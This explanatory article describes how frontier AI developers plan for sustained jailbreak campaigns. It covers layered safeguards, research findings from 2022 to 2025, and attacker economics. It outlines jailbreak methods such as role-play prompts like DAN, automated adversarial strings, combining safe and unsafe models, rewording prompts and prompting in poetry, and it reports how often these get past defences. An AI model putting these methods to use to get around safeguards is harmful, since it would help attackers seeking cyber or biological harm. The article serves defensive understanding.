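# How AI developers plan for persistent jailbreak campaigns against frontier models

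## What a jailbreak campaign is and what stands in its way

A jailbreak is a way of getting past an AI model's safeguards. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes to stop people using the model for serious harm, especially cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. A jailbreak campaign is a sustained effort to find, keep and use jailbreaks. The attackers try repeatedly, learn from failures and often use many accounts. Campaigns matter most against frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, because those are the most useful to an attacker.

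The companies that build frontier models do not expect their safeguards to hold every time. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof, and that it expects people to find jailbreaks in its own. It had released Claude Fable 5 three weeks earlier with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Planning for a campaign therefore includes planning for some attempts to succeed.

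### Jailbreaks, stolen models and prompt injection

People often discuss jailbreaks together with two other security problems that call for different defences. One is theft of a model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training that make up the model. A thief who has the weights can run the model on other machines, without the filters that run on the developer's servers. Ordinary computer security has to prevent such theft. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model lists the encryption of stored copies of the model separately from resistance to jailbreaks.

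The other problem is prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model will read while working. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant has hidden text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, so the model may follow the hidden instruction. In a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker, but here the recruiter is an honest user and the attacker is a third party, so checking the recruiter's identity would not stop the attack. The two problems can overlap. Blue41, a security team at the Belgian university KU Leuven, treats jailbreaking as a goal and prompt injection as one method of reaching it.

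### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Jailbreaks vary widely in how much they unlock. Suppose a developer forbids its model to help with baking and, as a precaution, also sets its filter to block questions about ovens and kitchen scales, most of which have nothing to do with baking. These extra, probably harmless requests are the filter's safety margin. A user who gets an answer about oven temperatures has found only a minor jailbreak, because the filter failed within that margin.

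A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour and little else. If a model were forbidden to help with baking, for example, a narrow jailbreak might produce a recipe for lemon tart but not for sponge cake. A universal jailbreak lets a user work with the model across a whole class of forbidden tasks as if its safeguards were absent. In the baking example, the user could get any recipe and come back for advice if the cake sank.

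Published definitions of a universal jailbreak share this idea but differ in strictness. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) defines one as any prompt, script or harness (software wrapped around a model) that lets a user interact with the model as though it had no safeguards. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define it more strictly, as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns a question into an input to which the model responds just as it would with unrestricted access. A method that draws out weaker or garbled answers would not qualify. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk on the work of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, Davies spoke of a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information over the many exchanges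 that a harmful project requires, so getting a single toxic remark would not be enough.

Developers rank universal jailbreaks far above others in large part because of the number of exchanges a harmful task can take. Anthropic reasons in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that when harm depends on completing several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak for one step must find another for the next, which is slow but possible. Under the draft, Anthropic may therefore raise a jailbreak's rating if it can be combined with others that haven't been fixed.

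### From a single attempt to a campaign

Someone who tricks a model into one rude answer and posts a screenshot has made a single attempt. A campaign differs first in making many attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. If safeguards stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts (an invented figure), a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

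Real attempts are not independent, and this helps the attacker, who can learn from each refusal roughly where the model's limits are. The developer's best response is to limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker needs 50 accounts to make 1,000 attempts. Attackers with money can buy more accounts and hire skilled people. The attacker's goal determines what happens after the first success. Someone who only wanted a screenshot can stop, while someone who wants to break into a bank still has to carry out the attack and has good reason to keep the jailbreak secret.

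There is no agreed point at which persistence becomes a campaign. Clymer and colleagues, who set out how a hypothetical developer might argue that its safeguards suffice, count a misuse attempt as serious once a novice with less than $30,000 has spent more than two weeks on it. That novice is at the low end of the range of attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money and sellers of commercial spyware. Anthropic reports that the sophisticated and persistent actors test its safeguards continuously. Because the report covers only cases Anthropic caught, it shows that such campaigns exist but gives little evidence of how many there are.

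### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a hosted frontier model to search a program for security flaws. Developers arrange the defences below in roughly the same order, though the details vary and not every model has all of these defences.

Account checks come before any checks on the request itself. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer verifies customers' identities so that someone who loses an account has trouble opening another. A developer can also treat some accounts more strictly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a setting that makes the model refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company rates as higher risk. At best, such checks establish who holds an account, not who is using it. Anthropic's threat report describes an attacker who worked for roughly three weeks with a stolen API key, the code that gives a customer's software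 access to an AI model. A developer may also know little about its honest customers. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals off two of its models, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone.

Next, a safety classifier checks the request. This is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that blocks requests it classifies as dangerous. A search for security flaws is a borderline case, and the developer has to choose which way the classifier should err. A wide safety margin lets fewer harmful requests through but blocks more harmless ones by mistake (false positives). For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than at any earlier launch. To soften the effect, it has Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answer blocked requests. According to Anthropic, the safeguards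 were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

A classifier that reads one request at a time can miss a harmful task split into harmless-looking steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, warns that users can get around some classifiers this way or by spreading a task over several accounts. Classifiers also can't catch traffic that never reaches them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap of this kind, from May 2025 to April 2026.

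A request that passes the classifier reaches the model, which the developer has trained to refuse harmful requests. This training changes how the model behaves on the surface but leaves its underlying abilities in place, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, so a model that refuses a direct request may comply with the same request in another form. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other defences to stop.

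Some developers also run an activation probe while the model works on its answer. The probe is a small detector that checks the model's internal signals for signs of misuse and takes little compute to run. It can detect misuse even when the request and the answer both look harmless. However, developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the model, and it may miss misuse that differs from its training examples.

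A second classifier then checks the answer. In Clymer and colleagues' example, it reads the request and the answer together, so it may catch a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question. Some classifiers do this while the model is still writing and can stop it partway. But they check only the current exchange, which may not reveal the user's wider project if the user already has the other pieces from an earlier session or a textbook.

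Log review is the defence best suited to recognising a campaign. Developers keep requests and answers for a limited time and search them for patterns, then suspend or ban accounts and use what they find to repair the classifiers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for the company's most capable models from June 2026, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Automated systems search the conversations. Employees cannot read them by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can open those that the systems flag.

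This review comes late, when the user may already have the answers, and it reduces privacy. Many businesses, particularly in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models whose developer kept their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced in September 2026 that such customers would be able to keep the logs in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's automated systems scan them. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with no data retention, and so presumably without the review that depends on it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) had previewed a similar scheme in August. It listed repeated probing of safeguards and coordination across accounts among the risks that checks on single interactions can miss.

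### Defence in depth

Security engineers call this arrangement defence in depth. It combines several imperfect layers of protection that fail in different ways. How much the extra layers help depends mostly on how different their failures are. If three layers each miss one attack in ten, independently of one another, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But if they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

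Attackers look for inputs that every layer will misjudge, so the true figure for a skilled campaign probably lies between the two. A developer can also overestimate its protection by counting layers, because two classifiers and a trained refusal all depend on much the same text, and a disguise that works on one may work on the others. Account histories and logs give the developer a different sort of evidence. If a disguised prompt gets past the classifier today, the developer can still see that the same account was refused 40 times last week.

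For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum describes testing safeguards individually, which helps to locate a weakness, and together, which can expose failures that appear only in combination. The aim is also more modest than blocking every jailbreak. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic wrote that it wanted any remaining universal jailbreaks to be slow and costly enough for it to detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

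### Dual use

The request to search a program for security flaws is dual use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A company's engineers might make it to repair the flaws, and a criminal might use identical wording to find a way in. Biology has the same difficulty, since knowledge of how pathogens work helps vaccine research but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

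Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four groups. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than they help defenders. It also blocks high-risk dual-use requests, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), although security professionals do this every day in authorised tests. It allows many low-risk dual-use requests but blocks a large fraction as part of the safety margin. Benign work, such as debugging, should pass.

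The search for flaws can fall into more than one of these groups, depending on uplift, or how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. Anthropic accepts Fable 5 finding flaws that other widely available models can also find, and tries to prevent it from finding flaws that they can't. The boundary can therefore move, since many models may be able to find a flaw next year that only one can find this year.

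In the high-risk group, legitimate and harmful work differ in who is doing it and with whose permission. A classifier can't determine that from the text alone, so developers look at the account and offer trusted access, which gives vetted users a version of a model with fewer safeguards. For example, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. At launch, Anthropic limited it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

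### Hosted and downloadable models

Nearly every safeguard on the request's path depends on the developer, or a cloud company working with it, running the model. Users of a hosted model send their requests to someone else's servers, so the developer can put checks between the user and the model. Other developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. When a user runs such a model at home, the developer has no account to close and no logs to search, and a classifier operates only if the user installs one.

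Trained refusals remain in a model when its weights are released, but they are easy to remove. The Frontier Model Forum reports that a little further training, sometimes on just dozens of harmful examples, can undo them. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data is harder to undo, though users can supply the missing knowledge later, and removing everything dual-use would ruin the model for medicine and security work. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. That ratio must depend heavily on which closed models are compared, because developers differ widely in how much they spend on safeguards.

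A developer that learns of a jailbreak in a hosted model can retrain its classifier and protect every user of the service at once. It cannot do this for copies of the model that people have already downloaded or stolen.

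## What jailbreak research from 2022 to 2025 taught developers

Between 2022 and 2025, researchers gave developers several reasons to stop expecting that they could fix jailbreaks one at a time until few were left to find. Jailbreaks had at first looked like ordinary software bugs, because the developer of a hosted model can repair it for every user at once. Today's plans for jailbreak campaigns largely follow from that research.

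### The first public prompts

OpenAI trained ChatGPT to refuse some harmful requests, but users got past the refusals within a day of its release at the end of November 2022. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a blog post, lists several methods from that first day. On 4 December the software developer Simon Willison noted that people were calling the practice "jailbreaking". *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a forum post from the same week, describes retrying the methods to get help hotwiring a car. One had stopped working, apparently because OpenAI had patched it, but a longer prompt of the same kind still worked.

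Many of the early prompts asked ChatGPT to play a character to whom its rules did not apply. The best known was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* describes how users used it to get slurs and conspiracy theories from the chatbot. By the spring of 2023, jailbreaking had become a hobby. Metz's *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023) profiled a 22-year-old student whose website let visitors submit jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked. OpenAI told Metz that it learned from people who pushed its models to their limits, though it might suspend or ban those who kept breaking its rules. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, predicted a race in which updates would disable some jailbreaks and users would find others.

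In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 79% did so only once, but 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts worked about 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days.

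OpenAI responded by updating ChatGPT in November 2023, after which about 71% of the jailbreak prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues then reworded the prompts that still worked best. Changing 1% of the words raised their success rate only from 48% to 52%, but changing 10% raised it to 86%. The update seems to have blocked particular wordings more than the methods behind them. These rates are weak evidence about weapons requests, since the test questions covered everything OpenAI's rules then prohibited, and jailbreaks worked best on questions about political lobbying. But the results gave developers good reason to test a patch on reworded versions of a prompt before considering the jailbreak fixed.

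### Why safety training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) offers an explanation for the steady supply of new jailbreak prompts. A chatbot gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. The paper argues that this process leaves two weaknesses.

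Safety training can fail because of what researchers call competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to do what the user asks, and to be safe. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can word a request so that refusing would mean disobeying harmless-looking instructions or producing a very unlikely continuation of the text. The model's other training may then outweigh its safety training.

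The conflict is present in the mathematics of the training. Wei and colleagues take the example of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which GPT-4's training built. In simplified form, its training maximised

reward for good answers − penalty for drifting from the earlier model + reward for still predicting ordinary text.

The last two terms keep the model fluent and knowledgeable, but they also limit how far safety training can move it away from what it learned before. More data or a larger model would not remove that trade-off.

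The other weakness is mismatched generalisation, where safety training covers less ground than capability training. Pretraining includes far more languages, formats and subjects than any set of refusal examples could. A model trained to refuse baking questions in English, French and German might still give out recipes in Welsh. It would understand the request, but nothing in its safety training would resemble it closely enough to trigger a refusal.

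To test these ideas, Wei and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Most of the methods exploited one or both weaknesses. The 32 harmful requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, so the companies had already had a chance to train against them. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none. The best single method against GPT-4 got answers to 94% of the requests, and the best against Claude got answers to 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then used 317 further requests that they had not seen while designing the attacks. At least one of the three strongest methods worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude.

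The researchers also altered some methods to remove the element thought to cause the conflict. Reversing the instructions in one method cut its success rate on GPT-4 from 25% to zero, which supports the explanation. The support is indirect because they could not examine the companies' training data. They counted any answer on the right topic as a success without checking its quality, so the figures measure how often refusals failed, and an attacker might have found some of the answers useless.

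Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, a known type of attack. Every role-play jailbreak failed, and the model even refused a harmless request presented in the same way, but it remained vulnerable to other methods.

Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from certain disguised requests because it could not interpret them, while GPT-4 could and sometimes complied. This gave reason to doubt that more capable models would recognise attempts to trick them, and each new ability may therefore need its own safety training. The researchers called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. That makes it harder for developers to keep classifiers small and cheap to run, since a classifier cannot flag a request that it cannot interpret.

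Later results mostly support this. In data from a public attack competition, Davies found that models' scores on a test of general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. He attributed the larger improvements to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) retested the mismatched generalisation explanation with combined attacks and reported that it still holds.

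### Attacks written by a program

Jailbreaks in early 2023 still took human ingenuity, which limited how fast new ones could appear. In July, Zou, Wang and colleagues weakened that limit with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They used a program to find strings of text that made small, downloadable models comply with harmful requests, then tried the same strings on commercial models whose inner workings they could not see.

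Many of the strings also worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. When several strings were tried on each of 388 harmful requests, at least one succeeded for 87% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM 2 and 47% on GPT-4. Without the strings, GPT-3.5 complied with about 2% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8%.

Zou and colleagues told the companies before publishing and expected their examples to stop working. But blocking those examples would not stop anyone from running the search again to find new ones. An attacker can also run the search on a private computer, where the developer cannot see the failed attempts. The first attempt sent to the hosted model may then succeed, before a rule that closes accounts after a certain number of suspicious requests can take effect. After this, developers could hardly expect to eliminate jailbreaks by patching them one at a time.

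The attack worked better on some models than on others, and Claude 2 complied with only 2% of the requests. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were vulnerable partly because Vicuna, one of the small models, was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, and attacks often transfer between models related in this way. The researchers also thought that a filter on Claude's chat website had blocked some of the attempts.

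### Harmless answers in combination

A model that refused every harmful request could still contribute to harm. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies an attacker who gives the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a frontier model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that will do them.

One experiment tested whether models could be used to produce a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then a frontier model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, succeeded about 2% of the time because it was not good enough at programming. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. Dividing the task into steps accounted for little of the improvement, since Llama 2 reached only 3% when it did all the steps itself.

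How much the frontier model helped depended on which downloadable model the attacker combined it with. Claude's help roughly doubled the success rate of Mistral 7B, another downloadable model, from 24% to 50%. The exact rates are uncertain because one language model wrote the tasks and another marked the results, but the gap between 3% and 43% is probably too large for marking errors to explain.

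Claude received harmless requests and answered them as its developer intended, so no safeguard failed. Jones and colleagues therefore argue that the risk would persist "even for systems that cannot be jailbroken". A perfect classifier that judged one request at a time would have let all of the requests through, and the developer would see only its own model's share of the work in its logs. The developer also has to repeat its risk assessment after release, because any new model from another company can be combined with its own in new ways.

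The weaker model in such a pair has since become easier to obtain. In *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times story in The Star, the head of an AI security company said that removing the safeguards from downloadable models had been very complicated a year earlier, but that people could now do it from a phone.

### Testing against attackers who adapt

Researchers kept proposing jailbreak defences, and many reported that almost no attacks got through. Something similar had happened in image recognition, where researchers had known since about 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. Many published defences against such changes worked well in their designers' tests but failed soon afterwards, because the tests used attacks that predated the defence.

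The remedy was to test against an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works. If the designer then changes the defence, the attacker can build a new attack against the changed version.

They also recommend scoring each input by whichever attack works best on it. Suppose one attack succeeds only on the first half of a test set and another only on the second half. Each scores 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them succeeds every time. Wei and colleagues saw the same effect with Claude v1.3, where the best single method succeeded 84% of the time and choosing the best method for each input raised that to 100%.

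Good adaptive tests are hard to carry out. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got around thirteen defences published at leading conferences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

Research on language models largely repeated the earlier mistake. Many designers tested their defences on fixed lists of old jailbreaks, or used automated attacks without adjusting them to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, although most of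 the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Only two of the twelve defences targeted jailbreaks, and the attacks beat them 98% and 100% of the time. The other ten targeted prompt injection. Four of those ten were filters, the defences most similar to the safety classifiers that developers put around frontier models. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks and the fourth let through 71%. However, the attacking program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and a developer has no reason to reveal that score. Nasr and colleagues still regard filters as useful against unsophisticated attackers.

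The study also included a competition with more than 500 human participants, who got past the defences in every scenario. On a selected subset, people collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Zou and colleagues' automated search had needed about 256,000 queries to produce one short string, and two years later skilled people still routinely outdid automated attacks. Passing an automated test therefore gave developers weak evidence that a defence would survive a campaign by experts.

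The study's main limitation for campaign planning is that it did not consider the time and resources an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. They generally tested each defence in isolation, without the account bans and log review that surround a commercial model. A safeguard that fails such a test might still take a real attacker several months and many accounts to break.

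### A change of aim

Some developers had begun to plan around that possibility before the study appeared. In November 2024 Peng, Michael and colleagues, several of whom worked at Anthropic, pointed out in *Rapid Response* that a decade of work on image classifiers had brought limited progress towards models that no one could fool. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and use the first few examples of each to train a classifier against the whole family. In their tests, this worked well on close variants and less well on more distant ones.

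Developers who rely on rapid response accept that some attackers will succeed for a while. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much help an attacker needs to cause harm. A fix that arrives a week later is too late if one answer was enough, but losing access after a week could stop an attacker who needs months of help with a biological weapon.

Anthropic applied this reasoning when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets out the company's plan to make universal jailbreaks much harder to find, identify those that people do find, and use them to improve the defences within days to weeks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers provided the real-time protection, though the company acknowledged in the same document that "no classifier is perfect".

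The new aim was also narrower. At launch the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic did not try to stop people extracting single, commonly available facts, and it worried less about jailbreaks that made the model's answers much worse. Getting Claude to say something rude would not count as a failure of this plan, and neither would many narrow jailbreaks.

Later evidence fits the more modest aim better than the old one. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, although the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse had risen fortyfold between two models released six months apart. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below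 an estimated cost of $14,000. The cost of breaking the four models it tested varied more than a hundredfold, so developers have not all made the same progress. Safeguards outside the priority areas can still be weak. The New York Times story describes Italian researchers getting past the safety controls of 31 AI systems just by writing harmful requests as poems.

To make jailbreaks short-lived, the developer also has to find out about them. In 2023, hobbyists posted theirs on public websites, where OpenAI could read them. According to The Star, some people who discover a jailbreak now keep it to themselves so they can use it before the company blocks it.

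## Why attackers persist, and what makes an attack too expensive

People who find a jailbreak may publish it, sell it, report it for a reward or keep it for themselves. Their goals affect both this choice and how much effort they will make before giving up. A developer that can't make jailbreaks impossible can still try to make them take more effort or money than they are worth to the attacker, but the amount needed differs greatly between attackers.

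### What different attackers want

Criminals want money, and a model that can break into company networks could bring them ransom payments or data to sell. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it wrote that it expected people who could profit from cyberattacks to try to get around its safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does not expect AI to change hostile actors' goals very much, but considers it highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their work (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026). Criminals are probably the easiest serious attackers to deter by raising costs, since they can make money in other ways.

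States want intelligence or the ability to sabotage an opponent's systems. A spy agency does not need an operation to pay for itself, so it can assign salaried staff to a jailbreak for months, and it has little reason to tell anyone if they succeed. But a state with skilled hackers already has other ways into an opponent's systems, so a jailbreak may save it time without giving it an entirely new ability.

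Someone trying to make a biological weapon is not looking for a profit either. Making an attack harder stops such a person only if it takes more money, skill or patience than they have. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but by June 2026 it was no longer certain that this was enough. It was concerned about well-resourced malicious actors seeking help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without having been explicitly trained for the task. The skill is useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, although this considerably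 hinders honest researchers.

Rival developers want answers in bulk as training data for distillation. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts of this kind and worries that the resulting copies could reach the public without suitable safeguards. Unlike other misuse, distillation doesn't depend much on any single answer. If a classifier blocks 1% of a rival's requests, the rival still gets 99% of its training data, so the developer has to recognise the operation as a whole.

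Hobbyists mostly want recognition, which they get by publishing their jailbreaks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported one such case. Bounty hunters want payment, so they report what they find to the developer. Both groups help the developer find weaknesses, but a hobbyist's post also gives other people a method they could not have found themselves.

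Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that pays people who report jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice attacker might conceivably spend. These purchases take the cheap jailbreaks off the market, but the developer would not outbid a state.

### What a model can do without its safeguards

In November 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested what frontier models could do with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is roughly what a perfect universal jailbreak would achieve. The target was Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models in its title compromised the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

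The models began with a connection to the network but no login details. Their goal was administrative control of the part that held the fictional company's research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

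Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. The network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services, but it is unclear whether that helped or hindered the models.

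AISI noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could also improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The $168 covers only the use of the model, not the cost of finding a jailbreak, obtaining accounts or turning access into something valuable. Even so, $168 is probably less than a security consultant charges for a day, so the price of running the model would deter almost no one.

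AISI said the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber capabilities. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Such a model could do much of the work for which an attacker would otherwise need a team of specialists.

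### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money has reason to go ahead only if

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attack.

A jailbreak is worthwhile only if the jailbroken model leaves the attacker better off than the best alternative would, and that alternative may be a cheaper tool.

Suppose a criminal gang could earn $200,000 from a break-in, with a 10% chance of success using a downloadable model and a 30% chance using a jailbroken frontier model. If other costs are the same, the extra 20 percentage points are worth $40,000 on average, so the gang should pay up to that much for a jailbreak. If a better downloadable model then raises the 10% chance to 25%, the most the gang should pay falls to $10,000. A $14,000 jailbreak would no longer be worth paying for, even though the developer's safeguards have not changed. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or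 GPT-5.6 Sol below $14,000. The other figures are invented.

A universal jailbreak can also be used in more than one attack. At the original odds, it would be worth up to $800,000 if the gang could use it on 20 similar victims before the developer blocked it, but $80,000 if the developer blocked it after two. Blocking jailbreaks quickly therefore discourages people from searching for them, as well as protecting some of the victims.

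The real alternatives are improving quickly. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes an AISI comparison in which downloadable models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on an easier simulated network. A long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both downloadable Chinese models. An attacker could therefore make about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But extra runs help only if the model has some chance of succeeding, and GPT-5.6 Sol's repeated failures on Zero Energy show that a slightly older model may have little or none.

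A seven-month delay matters more when the frontier is moving faster. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task frontier models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). At that rate, a model seven months behind could handle tasks only a little over a third as long (2^(−7/4.7) ≈ 0.36). The gap may now be larger. AISI cautioned that its comparisons did not predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models have come out since.

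Successive closed models can also differ greatly in capability. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the most difficult category. Jailbreaking the newest model may therefore help an attacker a lot if an easy flaw is enough, but it may not help at all if the attacker needs an exceptional one.

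Many attackers seem to manage without the newest models. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to ready-made attack software used with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools offered only what a typical attacker could already get. Stronger safeguards on frontier models would not have prevented most of these attacks, but they matter more when the target is well defended and the alternatives to frontier models fail.

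### Whether jailbroken models lose ability

A jailbreak may get a model to answer but make the answer worse. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. It reduces the chance that an attack will succeed, so a large tax would protect people even after the safeguards fail.

Early results gave developers some reason to count on jailbreaks making models less useful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that some jailbreaks made models up to 91% less useful, and the loss was no smaller in more capable models. But a jailbreak's success rate did not reliably predict the size of the loss, and a few methods caused almost none.

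Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about stronger models. The Anthropic researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave the models multiple-choice tests, mostly in biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and counted the best result, much as a determined attacker would.

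When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed its maximum amount of reasoning, and still did better on every test than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Stronger models were better at interpreting disguised requests, which explains much of the difference. The strongest attack in the study reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%, and versions of it that were better at evading the safety classifier did not degrade the answers any further.

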